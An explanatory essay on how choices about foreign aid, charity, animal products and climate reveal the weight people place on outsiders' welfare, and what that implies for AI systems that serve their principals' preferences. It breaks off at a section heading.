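# How much people's choices weight distant strangers, future generations and animals, and what an AI serving those choices would do for them

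## How a choice reveals a weight on someone else's welfare

Many everyday choices affect people and animals that the chooser will never meet. A government divides its budget between its own citizens and foreign aid. A household gives some of its income to charity or keeps all of it, a shopper buys the cheap eggs or the cage-free ones, and a parliament decides how much to spend now on the climate that future generations will live in. Each choice involves giving something up, so it shows something about how much the chooser cares about those affected. Economists and psychologists measure this with a welfare weight, which is how much a gain to someone else counts in a person's choices relative to an equal gain to the chooser or to a compatriot. A person who gives a stranger a weight of 1 treats the stranger's welfare as equal to her own, while at a weight of 1/50 she would give up one unit of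 her own welfare only if the stranger gained at least fifty.

These weights bear on artificial intelligence because people are delegating more and more decisions to it. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals even if that harms third parties, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. For example, the operator of a social network builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement and keeps using it after finding out that it also polarises users politically. The model does what the operator wants, but it harms everybody else. Korinek and Balwit note that direct alignment takes account of others only to the extent that the person setting the goals is altruistic. The two kinds of alignment would coincide if that person were a perfect altruist, although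 they add that an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator. Most people care somewhat about others, but much less than about themselves, so how much a directly aligned AI would help outsiders depends on how much weight the people directing it give to outsiders' welfare.

### Principals and non-principals

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out. For an AI system, a principal is a person or body whose instructions or preferences the system acts on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its platform, and the users of those products.

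A non-principal is anyone the system affects without acting on their instructions or preferences. Anthropic's examples are parties to the conversation, such as the other person when Claude translates for a user. The term can also cover people and animals outside the conversation, such as a hen, a child born in 2150, or a garment worker whose factory loses an order because a purchasing agent found a cheaper factory.

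A developer can also design an AI to have some concern for those who aren't its principals. Anthropic distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from the people whose interests it should give weight to. When Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. An outsider's welfare can therefore affect what the AI does through the principal's own concern, which welfare weights measure, or through the developer's rules.

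### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

A system that serves its principals needs evidence of their preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI could follow, including a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, and the person's preferences and values. The word "preferences" itself covers three things that can differ.

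A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses when the choice involves giving something up. In the simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person who picks X when Y was also available shows that she finds X at least as good as Y. A stated preference is one that someone reports in a survey or a hypothetical choice. A reflective preference is what someone would want after learning more and thinking longer. In a demanding philosophical version, the person has all the relevant information, is calm and makes no errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe such a preference, and the encyclopedia acknowledges that there seems to be no easy way to work it out from people's actual preferences.

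A shopper might buy the cheapest eggs but tell a pollster that she opposes cages. After a day on a battery farm, she might start paying more for cage-free eggs, or she might decide that hens matter less to her than she had told the pollster. An AI that ordered her groceries would treat hens differently depending on whether it followed her past purchases, her answer to the pollster, or the preferences she would have after visiting the farm.

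There is a good practical case for following choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested how people can best convey their preferences to an AI agent. As few as two observed choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the prompt that person wrote. The subjects had trouble putting what they wanted into words, and they often mistook the less accurate method for the better one.

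Predicting what people will choose, however, is a different task from finding out what is good for them or what they would endorse. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 percent had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, between 86 and 96 percent had. The new default is unlikely to have changed what so many employees really wanted from retirement. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly argues that people say they want accuracy but spread falsehoods online faster and farther than truths, so an AI trained on that behaviour would reproduce their misconceptions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that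 revealed preferences are not enough to align AI with human values. Still, most of the evidence on how people weight outsiders' welfare comes from their choices, so the first job is to interpret those choices correctly.

### The stopping rule

Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, give the psychologists' formula. A person choosing between two outcomes picks the one with the higher value of

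own welfare + λ × the other person's welfare,

where λ (lambda) is the weight. At zero she is indifferent to the other person, and below zero she would pay to harm them. The formula makes no claim about her motives. λ captures the sum of everything that moves her to help, including social norms and her reputation as well as concern.

Suppose Alice can have $5 for herself or $10 for Bob. If a dollar is worth the same to both of them, she gives Bob the $10 only if her λ exceeds 0.5. Her answer shows only whether her λ is above or below 0.5. Qi and colleagues calculate that an experimenter would need 49 such questions to measure a λ between −2 and 3 to within 0.1. Their alternative is a slider on which each additional unit for the other person costs the chooser more than the last, so the point where she stops gives her λ in a single response.

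Donating money works much like the slider. The first dollar a donor gives away is the one she misses least, and each further dollar costs her a little more. She goes on giving as long as the next dollar does more good, by her own weighting, in the recipient's hands than in hers. She stops when

value of the last dollar to the donor = weight × share of the dollar that arrives × value of a dollar to the recipient.

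*Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) applies this rule to governments by comparing actual foreign aid with what a simulated world income tax would transfer.

Getting a number out of the rule requires an assumption about how the value of a dollar falls as income rises. It is widely accepted that the value does fall. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs*, a paper on weighing the costs and benefits of policies, starts from the premise that a dollar of consumption produces more welfare for a poor person than for a rich one. A convenient assumption is logarithmic utility, which means that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount of welfare, and the value of one more dollar is 1 divided by income.

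Consider a donor who has $50,000 a year left after her gifts, and a recipient who lives on $1,000. One more dollar is worth 1/50,000 to the donor and 1/1,000 to the recipient, so it does 50 times as much good there. If the donor stops at this point and the whole dollar arrives, then

1/50,000 = weight × 1 × 1/1,000,

and her weight on the recipient is 1/50. If only half of each dollar arrives, the same gift implies a weight of 1/25. She must care twice as much to give the same amount through a channel that loses half of it.

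The gift alone fixes only the product of the weight and the share that arrives. In May 2002 the singer Bono and the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, toured Africa together and disagreed in public about aid at every stop. As Kopczuk and colleagues present the dispute, Bono's position implied that rich countries gave little because they cared little, while O'Neill blamed waste and corruption. Aid figures cannot settle the argument, because a low weight and a leaky channel produce the same small transfer. For Ethiopia, the authors put the product implied by American aid at 1/2,000. If 5 percent of the aid arrived, the weight itself would be 1/100. (The share in the rule is the one that the donor expects to arrive, so a donor with mistaken beliefs about aid can look more or less caring than she is.)

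The inferred weight depends as much on the curve relating a dollar's value to income as on the leak. If the value of a dollar fell with the square of income, a dollar would do 2,500 times as much good for the recipient in the example, and the donor's weight would be 1/2,500. If it fell with the square root, the weight would be about 1/7. Kopczuk and colleagues found that the weight American aid implied for an Indian dropped from about 1/43 to 1/10,000 as they assumed a stronger social aversion to inequality. A single inferred weight is therefore unreliable as an exact figure, though comparisons between weights are more reliable when they all use the same curve.

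### What giving nothing reveals

Someone who gives nothing never reaches the stopping point, so an observer learns only that she valued keeping the first dollar at least as much as giving it. With the incomes above, and if no money is lost on the way, her weight is at most 1/50, but it could be just under 1/50, zero or negative. Qi and colleagues compare this to refusing someone your coat on a cold night, because you may value your own warmth slightly more than theirs or you may want them to freeze.

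The ceiling on the weight also rises when the donor doubts that her money will arrive. If she expects only a tenth of her dollar to arrive, giving nothing is compatible with any weight up to 1/5. Everyone gives nothing to the great majority of causes, so most of the zeros in the data are very weak evidence of how much people care.

### Why a share of income is not a weight

Figures on generosity are usually given as a percentage of national income or of a household's budget. A gift of 1 percent doesn't imply a weight of 1 percent, and people who give the same share don't necessarily care equally. Here are three donors who each give 1 percent of their income to people living on $1,000 a year, again with logarithmic utility.

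| Donor's income | Left after the gift | Weight if every dollar arrives | Weight if half arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $19,800 | about 1/20 | about 1/10 |
| $50,000 | $49,500 | about 1/50 | about 1/25 |
| $200,000 | $198,000 | about 1/200 | about 1/100 |

The richest donor gives ten times as many dollars as the poorest, but her choice reveals a tenth as much weight on someone else's welfare, because she gives up much less of her own welfare with each dollar.

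Prices also affect the weight, because a dollar usually buys more in a poor country. Kopczuk and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weight by the recipient country's price level relative to the donor's. In their model, prices in India are about a third of American prices. If the $1,000 in the example already measures what the recipient's income would buy at American prices, a donated dollar that buys three times as much does 150 times as much good as it would at home, and the middle donor's weight falls from 1/50 to 1/150.

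The share of income people give can also exaggerate differences in their concern for others. Suppose the recipients are so numerous that one person's gifts barely change their incomes, and every dollar reaches them. A donor earning $50,000 gives nothing if her weight on their welfare is 1/50. She gives 1 percent of her income if the weight is 1/49.5, and half if it is 1/25. Real donors' giving is less sensitive to the weight than this, but a tenfold gap in giving need not mean a tenfold gap in concern.

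The same problem arises with saving. As Beshears and colleagues note, a household that saves little may care little about its future, or it may care a good deal and underestimate what health care will cost. A weight is harder to obtain than a share, but if it is stable, it predicts what a person would do with a different income or a more reliable charity, which a share cannot.

### Three groups and the evidence about them

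Foreigners can speak for themselves but cannot vote in the countries whose choices affect them. Animals and people not yet born can do neither, and humans also eat animals.

Economists have applied the stopping rule most directly to government aid budgets, treating a whole country as the donor. Charitable gifts allow the same inference for households, and comparing richer givers with poorer ones shows whether generosity grows with wealth. The evidence on animals comes from what shoppers pay for meat and eggs and how citizens vote on farming standards. Discount rates, the yearly rates at which markets and governments mark down future benefits, imply a weight on future generations. Experimenters can set the price of generosity themselves, which removes much of the guesswork about prices and leaks. Surveys ask people directly whom they care about, without requiring them to give anything up.

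## Government budgets: foreign aid and the weight it implies

Governments of rich countries spend part of their budgets on people in poorer ones. The usual measure of this spending is official development assistance (ODA), which covers grants and cheap loans meant to promote the development and welfare of poorer countries. It excludes nearly all military aid. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, collects the figures from the 34 members of its Development Assistance Committee. It usually reports them as a share of gross national income, which is everything a country's residents earn in a year.

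These donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The share had been 0.34 percent a year earlier (OECD press release, 2026). After adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell 23.1 percent from 2024, the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent and accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Germany, France, Britain and Japan were among the 26 of 34 members that gave less. The OECD expects aid to fall another 5.8 percent in 2026, and Davies (2026), in *The confederacy of cutters*, forecasts that by 2028 it will be about 40 percent below its 2023 peak.

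People usually judge these figures against a target of 0.7 percent. *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target* (OECD) traces it to the 1960s, when the economist Jan Tinbergen estimated how much money poor economies needed from abroad to grow at a desirable rate. His work led to a proposed target of 0.75 percent, which an international commission lowered to 0.7 percent in 1969. The United Nations took it up in a resolution the next year. This history has little to do with how much anyone cares about foreigners. Only Norway (1.03 percent), Luxembourg (0.99), Sweden (0.85) and Denmark (0.72) exceeded the target in 2025. The United States never subscribed to it. According to *While Official Development Assistance collapses, work on alternatives is too slow* (Ellmers 2026), the country would have to give another $196.6 billion a year to reach the target. It gave $29.0 billion, so its share must be about 0.09 percent.

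### Whether the share rose as donors grew richer

It fell. Our World in Data (2025), which compiles long-run statistics, puts aid at 0.49 percent of donors' income in 1960 and 0.21 percent in 2000, with a recovery to 0.37 percent before the recent cuts. Over the same period the amount of aid, adjusted for inflation, rose from $39 billion to $213 billion. Donors ended up giving more than five times as much money and a smaller part of their income. (In 2018 the OECD began to count only the gift portion of loans, but that hardly affects the trend. In 2025 the new method raised the total by just 1.6 percent.)

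A donor with a constant weight on foreigners would instead have given a larger share of her income as she got richer. The earlier donor's recipients live on $1,000 and are too numerous for her gifts to change their incomes much. If her weight on them is 1/40, she keeps $40,000 and gives away everything above it. She gives 2.4 percent of an income of $41,000 and 20 percent of an income of $50,000. A government is unlikely to follow this rule exactly, but the share it gives should at least rise as the country gets richer.

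The income gap also widened. Donors were 10 times as rich as major recipients in 1960 and are now 24 times as rich, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. When transfers are small, the logarithmic weight is roughly the inverse of this ratio, so it fell from about 1/10 to about 1/24 if every dollar reached recipients. Part of the widening comes from changes in which countries belong to each group. The income at which countries become donors rose quickly, while the income at which they stop being major recipients hardly moved.

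Donor countries as a group gave a smaller share of their income as they grew richer, but a government whose country outgrows its peers apparently gives a slightly larger share than it otherwise would have. Fuchs, Dreher and Nunnenkamp (2012), in *Determinants of Donor Generosity*, followed 22 donors from 1976 to 2008 and found that a country's aid share rose with its income per head. Their regressions compare each donor with its own past and remove changes common to all donors in a given year, so a shared decline does not affect the result. A later version of the paper, with data to 2011, found a weaker effect once the regressions also compared donors with one another.

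### From optimal taxes to a weight on foreigners

The fullest attempt to derive a welfare weight from aid is still the 2002 paper by Kopczuk and colleagues. They began with the possibility that aid between countries is low because taxing rich people to pay poor people discourages both from working.

To test the excuse, they modelled 118 countries with about 93 percent of the world's population. In each country, people with different earning abilities choose how much to work, and the government sets a flat income tax and pays an equal grant to every resident. A higher tax reduces income inequality but leads people to work less. All governments are equally averse to inequality and choose the best tax for their own citizens. The United States chooses a tax rate of 36 percent and a yearly grant of $10,373. India chooses 47 percent, which funds a yearly grant of only $182.

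These national systems barely reduce global inequality. The Gini coefficient of world consumption, which is 0 when everyone consumes the same amount and 1 when one person consumes everything, is 0.695 with no taxes and 0.689 with the best national taxes. Most of the world's inequality lies between countries, and no government can tax the world's richest people to pay the world's poorest, because no country contains both.

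The paper then models a single border-neutral planner for the whole world, meaning one who counts a person's welfare the same wherever they live. The best world tax has a rate of 62 percent and pays everyone on Earth $3,112 a year, which was more than the average income of 73 countries at the time. It lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.25. Average welfare rises, even though the average person works less than half as much as under the national taxes and the 25 richest countries lose.

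Under this tax, the United States would send $16,432 per American to other countries every year, compared with the $33 per American it gave in 1998. The difference can't be explained by the tax discouraging work, because the planner has already taken that into account. Two explanations remain: Bono's, that concern for people abroad is low, and O'Neill's, that aid is wasted.

The paper estimates a government's weight on foreigners and the waste in aid together, using the national taxes to work out what one more dollar of public money is worth in each country. It then applies the stopping rule to a whole country as the donor, so a government gives until a public dollar spent abroad, after allowing for waste and its weight on foreigners, is worth as much to it as one spent at home.

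The model gives the value of a public dollar in both places. The ratio of those values, corrected for prices, equals the weight multiplied by the share of aid that arrives. The table lists some of the results for the United States beside each country's average consumption under the model's national taxes.

| Country | Average consumption | As a fraction of American consumption | Weight × share that arrives |
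|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $29,058 | 1 | 1 |
| Israel | $17,417 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Poland | $4,041 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Peru | $2,179 | 0.075 | 0.034 |
| India | $388 | 0.013 | 0.0035 |
| Ethiopia | $85 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |

The figure for France is 0.82. The average is 0.16, but it is not very informative because it combines rich countries near parity with poor countries near zero.

As in the earlier Indian example, the implied weights fall steeply as the assumed aversion to inequality rises, from 0.0235 to 0.0001 for India and from 0.20 to 0.01 for Poland. (The paper also gives figures of 0.32 and 0.19 for India, but those are for a world that already has the global tax, in which Indians are far richer.) According to the paper, the model also cannot aim aid at the poorest people within a country. If donors can do that, a dollar does more good than the model assumes, and the weights should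 be lower still.

### How little the weights depend on aid

The calculation takes the value of a public dollar from a simulation in which no money crosses borders, and treats the $33 of actual aid as close enough to zero to ignore. The weights therefore come almost entirely from income gaps. In the table, they fall as relative consumption falls, but faster, because the assumed curve is steeper than a logarithmic one.

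The figure of 0.82 for France is only a ceiling, because the United States does not send France aid. The model would still give 0.82 if Americans were wholly indifferent to the French. In the 1999 data behind the paper, Norway's national product per head was slightly higher than America's, so on a logarithmic curve a dollar is worth slightly less to a Norwegian. Norway's implied weight on Ethiopians would therefore be slightly lower than America's, even though Norway now gives about eleven times as large a share of its income in aid.

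The 2025 cuts would barely change the implied weight either. American aid fell from 0.24 percent of national income in 2023, by Our World in Data's figures, to about 0.09 percent in 2025, close to its 1998 level of 0.10 percent. The change leaves Americans about 0.15 percent better off, so on the logarithmic curve the value of their last dollar drops by about 0.15 percent, and so does the implied weight. The effect on recipients is larger. If a country lost 5 percent of its income when the aid stopped, a dollar would be worth about 5 percent more there, and a weight of 1/2,000 would become roughly 1/2,100. Raising American aid to the 0.7 percent target would also change the weight very little.

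If one accepts the curve, the method can still place a donor's weight within an order of magnitude. If the United States valued an Ethiopian at a tenth of an American and expected half of its money to arrive, it would give far more than either 0.09 or 0.24 percent. But the method cannot distinguish a generous donor from a mean one, because all donors give so little compared with what equal concern would require. In this model, a tiny change in the weight, or in the share of money the government expects to arrive, is enough to produce a 57 percent cut in aid, so such a cut does not show that Americans, or their government, care 57 percent less.

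### Later estimates

Kopczuk and colleagues choose the curve that relates a dollar's value to income, and solve for the weight. Later economists have mostly assumed that donors give everyone equal weight, and solved for the curve. The curve's steepness is called inequality aversion. At 0, a dollar is worth the same to everybody. At 1, the logarithmic case, it is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and at 2, a quarter as much.

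Tol (2008), in *Measuring International Inequality Aversion*, treated the OECD countries as one planner who gives aid until the donors' loss of welfare equals the recipients' gain. Because aid is tiny compared with incomes, the condition comes down to roughly this:

share that arrives × (donor's income ÷ recipient's income)^aversion = 1.

Assuming that a tenth of aid arrives, Tol found that inequality aversion fell from 0.79 in 1965 to 0.54 in 2005. The simplified formula gives 0.79 when donors are 18 or 19 times as rich as recipients, and 0.54 when they are 70 times as rich, so this estimate too depends mainly on the income gap. Tol concluded that rich countries had become less concerned about international inequality. The data would look the same if their aversion had stayed at 0.79 and they had come to expect only 3 or 4 cents of each dollar to arrive instead of 10.

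Economists who study how people value their own income usually assume a figure of 1 or more. If that is right, aid budgets imply, as Tol puts it, that rich countries would like the gap between rich and poor countries to be wider. More plausibly, rich countries give foreigners less weight than their own citizens, and because the estimate assumes equal weight, this lower concern shows up in the curve instead.

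The best evidence for this reading comes from comparing foreign aid with what governments do at home. *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2024) collects 435 estimates of inequality aversion from 24 studies. Estimates from domestic tax systems and income distributions mostly lie between 1 and 2, while those from foreign aid lie below 1. To convert this difference into a weight on foreigners, suppose that a government is as averse to inequality abroad as at home, that its citizens are 70 times as rich as the recipients of its aid, and that a fifth of the aid reaches them. The government then gives a foreigner about 1/14 of the weight it gives a compatriot if its aversion is 1, and about 1/1,000 if its aversion is 2.

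The estimates of aid losses that Del Campo and colleagues collected average 79 percent, which also means that roughly a fifth of the aid arrives. But eleven of the fifteen estimates come from a single study of aid to education in Zambia, where losses ranged from 89 to 96 percent, and a study of World Bank aid to 22 countries put the loss at 8 percent. With an aversion of 1, the 8 percent loss implies a weight of about 1/64 and the highest loss a weight of about 1/3. The aid data therefore don't settle the dispute between Bono and O'Neill, although even the highest loss implies that foreigners get well below equal weight on this curve.

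The contrast between home and abroad may also exaggerate the role of nationality. According to the paper, a change to a whole tax system has no identifiable loser, whereas in foreign aid everyone knows who pays. One survey in the paper's collection asked people to choose among international distributions of income without telling them who would give to whom. It found an inequality aversion of 2 to 3, as high as any of the domestic estimates. Some of the apparent indifference to foreigners could therefore be a dislike of paying, which people would also show if the recipient were a compatriot.

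### What else aid budgets pay for

Governments give aid partly to win allies, support their exporters and keep up ties with former colonies, but the stopping rule attributes all of it to concern for the recipients. If a government gets 90 cents' worth of influence for every dollar of aid, concern has to justify only the other 10 cents, and the true weight is a tenth of what the rule implies.

There is plenty of evidence for such motives. Kopczuk and colleagues cite an analysis by Alberto Alesina and David Dollar, who found that political and strategic considerations explain the distribution of government-to-government aid much better than the recipients' needs or policies do. Fuchs and colleagues survey evidence of similar motives behind the size of aid budgets. During the Cold War, Western aid rose and fell with Warsaw Pact military spending, but this link disappeared in the 1990s. The United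 States markedly increased its aid after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

Concern for welfare alone does not easily explain how aid is distributed among countries. *Allocating global aid to maximize utility* calculates where about $100 billion would do the most good, assuming that utility rises with the logarithm of income. All of it would go to the 19 poorest countries, which actually receive about 26 percent of aid. The richest developing countries, such as Brazil and China, are about sixteen times as rich as the poorest. A donor that is indifferent between sending its last dollar to Brazil and sending it to Madagascar is therefore giving a Brazilian about sixteen times the weight of someone in Madagascar, unless it expects far more of the money to reach people in Brazil. Doubts about how much aid the poorest countries can use well explain part of this pattern, but even after allowing for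 those doubts, the calculation gives these countries more than they now get.

In 2025 Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the committee's members, including the European Union's institutions, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Ukraine's total was the largest flow of aid to one country in any year on record, but it counts $20.4 billion in loans at face value, so the gift was smaller than the total. Ukrainians certainly needed help, but so did people in much poorer countries with no bearing on Europe's security, and their aid fell by 22 percent.

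Donor countries spend a good deal of their aid at home. Looking after refugees there made up 13.2 percent of the 2025 total. Britain has recently spent about a third of its aid budget inside Britain, up from 3 percent in 2010, according to Ritchie's *The UK is cutting its aid budget to the lowest level*. This spending helps foreigners who have already reached the donor country. Official aid rose by about a third between 2019 and 2023, but ONE Data's *Official development assistance* shows that it fell by 2 percent if refugee costs, aid to Ukraine and pandemic spending are excluded.

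Aid budgets also don't accurately reflect citizens' concern. Fuchs and colleagues found that last year's aid strongly predicts this year's, and that having an independent aid agency affects aid budgets. Neither has much to do with how voters feel about people in recipient countries. Voters may not know what aid costs them. Del Campo and colleagues infer ethical views from policy themselves, but they call it a "heroic assumption" that policies reflect what people believe is good.

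### Free-riding among donors

Strategic motives make aid overstate a government's concern for the poor, but free riding makes aid understate it. If several governments care about the same poor people, each benefits when another pays, so each has a reason to give less. Kopczuk and colleagues added this point when they published their paper in 2005.

Suppose thirty equally rich countries each give a weight of 1/100 to people for whom a dollar does 50 times as much good. A country that sends a dollar alone loses $1 and gains, by its own weighting, the equivalent of 50 cents, so none of them sends it. If all thirty sign a treaty to send a dollar each, every country still loses only $1 but gains the equivalent of $15, because it values the good done by all thirty dollars. We could infer from thirty aid budgets of zero that each country's weight is below 1/50, but not that the countries would refuse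 to pay for large transfers together. Aid budgets mostly show what governments do without a binding agreement, and the 0.7 percent target has never been binding.

It is less clear how much donors free-ride. If small donors relied on large ones to give, large countries would give a bigger share of their income, but most studies in the survey by Fuchs and colleagues find that they give a smaller share. There are other explanations for this, such as the lower administrative cost per dollar of a big aid programme. Free-riding donors would also cut back when others give more. The evidence on that is inconclusive, and one study found that an increase by one donor leads others to give more too.

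The withdrawal of the United States, the largest donor, is a new test of whether free-riding countries care about the recipients. If they do, they should replace some of the lost aid. Davies had expected countries that had not announced cuts to raise their spending at least in line with inflation, but their aid fell by 8 percent. One year is a short time to respond, because parliaments settle budgets well in advance, and many of these governments also had defence and debt to pay for. Some donors did act quickly for Ukraine, though none did so for the least developed countries. When the United States cut its aid to Ukraine by 91 percent, 23 other donors increased theirs and the European Union's institutions raised their own by 65 percent, so Ukraine ended the year with more aid than before.

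## Charitable giving, and whether it grows with wealth

Households can help people abroad, animals and future generations without waiting for a government to act. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Individuals gave $394.2 billion of this during their lifetimes and $62.2 billion through their wills, and foundations and companies gave the rest.

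The table shows some of these amounts as shares, assuming an American national income of roughly $32 trillion. That figure follows from Ellmers's estimate of how far American aid falls short of the 0.7 percent target.

| Recipients | Billions of dollars | Share of giving | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charities | 617.2 | 100% | 1.9% |
| Religion | 151.6 | 25% | 0.5% |
| International affairs | 33.0 | 5.3% | 0.10% |
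| Environment and animals | 24.6 | 4.0% | 0.08% |

The shares are approximate. Giving USA's categories add up to about $666 billion, $49 billion more than the total, partly because donors and charities can record the same gift in different years. That gap is larger than the amount given to international affairs.

Private gifts for international affairs exceeded the US government's official aid in 2025, which was $29.0 billion. A year earlier, the government had given about twice as much as private donors. Devex's *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* (2025) had raised the possibility of such a change, which happened almost entirely because the government cut its aid. Private gifts rose by about $1.3 billion, or roughly 4 cents for every dollar cut. Even that rise is uncertain, because Giving USA has lowered its estimate of international giving in 2024 from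 $35.5 billion to about $31.7 billion, a revision three times as large as the rise.

The way donors divide their gifts gives some information about welfare weights, as the division of aid between Brazil and Madagascar did, though none of these percentages is itself a weight. Suppose a donor supports an American food bank whose clients live on $20,000 a year and a foreign charity whose clients live on $1,000, and doesn't mind which organization gets her last dollar. On the logarithmic curve, the dollar does 20 times as much good abroad, so she gives the foreigner 1/20 of the weight she gives the American. If she expects only half as much of her money to reach the foreign clients as the American ones, the figure is 1/10.

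Many Americans seem to have doubts of this kind. CAF America (2026) reports that 60 percent of American adults surveyed had high trust in charities that work locally, but only 28 percent had high trust in those that work internationally. Part of the small international share may therefore reflect O'Neill's worry about waste more than a lack of concern.

The same survey covered 105 countries. Nigerians gave the largest share of their income in 2025, at 2.8 percent, and Japanese people the smallest, at 0.2 percent. Americans ranked 47th, with an average of 0.9 percent. *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends* (Uchida, 2026) reports a much higher US figure, 1.7 percent of disposable income. One likely reason for the gap is that an average across people gives a billionaire's share the same weight as anyone else's, while a national total includes every dollar the billionaire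 gives.

### What the totals hide

Giving USA sorts gifts by the kind of charity that receives them, which is often a poor guide to where the money ends up. Donations that a church sends to a clinic in Malawi still count as giving to religion. If religious bodies spent a tenth of their $151.6 billion abroad (a figure chosen only for illustration), counting that money as international giving would raise the international total by almost half. Many religious charities also appear in other categories. ECFA's *Study Finds Giving Exceeded $600 Billion in 2025* cites an earlier suggestion by Giving USA that faith-based giving could make up as much as 75 percent of all donations.

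The totals cover only gifts to American charities, so they leave out remittances, the money migrants send home to relatives. Remittances reach many poor households, but they mostly show how much migrants care about their own families. When a nurse in Chicago sends her mother in Manila $300 a month, we learn something about how much she cares about her mother but very little about how much she cares about other Filipinos.

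Tax relief makes donors look more generous than they are. If a donor with a marginal tax rate of 35 percent can deduct her gifts from her taxable income, giving a dollar costs her 65 cents and the government 35. The stopping rule should use the 65 cents, which lowers an implied weight of 1/50 to about 1/77. In 2025 only households that itemised their deductions got this discount, and many poorer households did not itemise. From 2026, a change in the law gives nearly all taxpayers some relief, as Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) explains.

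A few very rich people also account for a good deal of the money. Individual gifts of at least $600 million totaled $19.2 billion in 2025, up from $11.7 billion for the largest gifts of the year before. MacKenzie Scott gave $6.65 billion. The estate of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who died in 2018, paid out $3.1 billion, equal to about 30 percent of the year's increase in bequests. Michael Bloomberg, Bill Gates and Warren Buffett together gave $9.3 billion to foundations connected with them. Money given to a foundation can be counted twice in the totals, once when the donor gives it and again when the foundation grants it.

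### Animals and future generations

Giving USA doesn't separate donations for animals from donations for the environment, but American foundations, at least, give very little to animals. WellBeing International's *Animal Philanthropy in the USA* (2026) puts animal protection at around 0.25 percent of their funding. Foundation giving for animal welfare has grown quickly, from $35 million given by 42 foundations in 2000 to $275 million given by 73 in 2022, according to Animal Grantmakers' *Animal Philanthropy In The United States*.

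Animal Charity Evaluators' *Donating to a Dog Charity?* estimates that 95 percent of American donations to animal charities go to organisations for companion animals, 3 percent to those for farmed animals and 2 percent to those for laboratory animals. Animal Charity Evaluators raises money for the charities it recommends, and describes these figures as broad indicators. If all the money in Giving USA's category went to animals, 3 percent of it would be about $740 million, or 0.12 percent of all giving. The true amount must be lower because the category includes environmental charities, but Giving USA's figures don't show how much lower.

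Some donors may never have thought of giving to farmed animals. In Faunalytics' *The People Who Support Animal Causes*, people could divide a hypothetical donation among many kinds of charity. About 85 percent of people gave some of it to companion animals, and 26 percent gave some to farmed animals. No real money was involved, but many more people chose causes other than pets than did so in their actual giving, and Faunalytics concludes that those charities' low visibility explains part of the difference. If someone doesn't support a charity for chickens because she has never heard of one, we learn very little about how much weight she puts on chickens.

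None of Giving USA's categories records gifts for future generations, so its totals don't show how much weight donors give to future people. Environmental groups, universities and medical researchers all do work that will benefit people not yet born, but it benefits living people too, and donors may have only the living in mind. Gifts to foundations, which came to $79.1 billion in 2025, don't show this weight either. A foundation has to spend only 5 percent of its assets a year, so it can last for generations, but it may spend the money each year on people in need at the time.

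### How donations fall with distance

Donation records can show whether people favour those close to them. In *Universalism and Political Representation*, Enke, Fisman and colleagues (2024) used them to measure universalism, the degree to which a person's altruism stays the same as the recipient becomes more socially distant. They had data on 3.9 million donations, worth about $305 million, made from 2000 to 2016 through DonorsChoose, a website where American schoolteachers ask for money for classroom projects and donors choose which to fund.

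Enke and colleagues added up the donations from each congressional district to every other district and estimated an equation that amounts to

log of donations from district A to district B = A's overall giving + B's overall appeal + θ × log of the distance between them.

The first term accounts for everything that makes people in A give more to all schools, such as high incomes. The second accounts for everything that leads all donors to give more to B, such as poor schools or a large number of projects. θ (theta) is the slope of A's giving with respect to distance, and each donor district has its own. If θ is −0.5, doubling the distance cuts donations by about 29 percent. If θ is zero, distance makes no difference and the district is fully universalist.

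Miles are an imperfect measure of social distance, because people who have moved around the country may give to faraway schools where they have friends. Enke and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with Facebook data, treating two districts as close if a random user in one is likely to be friends with a random user in the other. The two sets of slopes have a correlation of 0.73. The researchers combined them into a single score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which ranks districts but does not show the percentage by which donations fall with distance.

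Districts that favoured the Democrats in the 2012 presidential election have an average universalism score of 0.38, and those that favoured the Republicans average −0.49. In a district one standard deviation more universalist, Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives win about 13 percentage points more of the vote, or 5.5 points more after controls for income, education, ethnicity and geography. Richer districts also tend to be more universalist, with a correlation of 0.45 between the score and the logarithm of median household income.

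The political results are similar when donations within the donor's own state are excluded, so parents funding their own child's classroom do not explain the pattern. However, the site may attract different kinds of people in different places. If universalists in Democratic districts and localists in Republican ones were especially likely to use it, the districts would look more different than they are.

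The recipients are all American schools, most of them in poor areas, so the study shows only whether donors treat distant Americans like nearby ones. The slope also doesn't measure how much people give, since a district could spread its donations evenly across the country and give almost nothing.

### Whether richer people give a larger share

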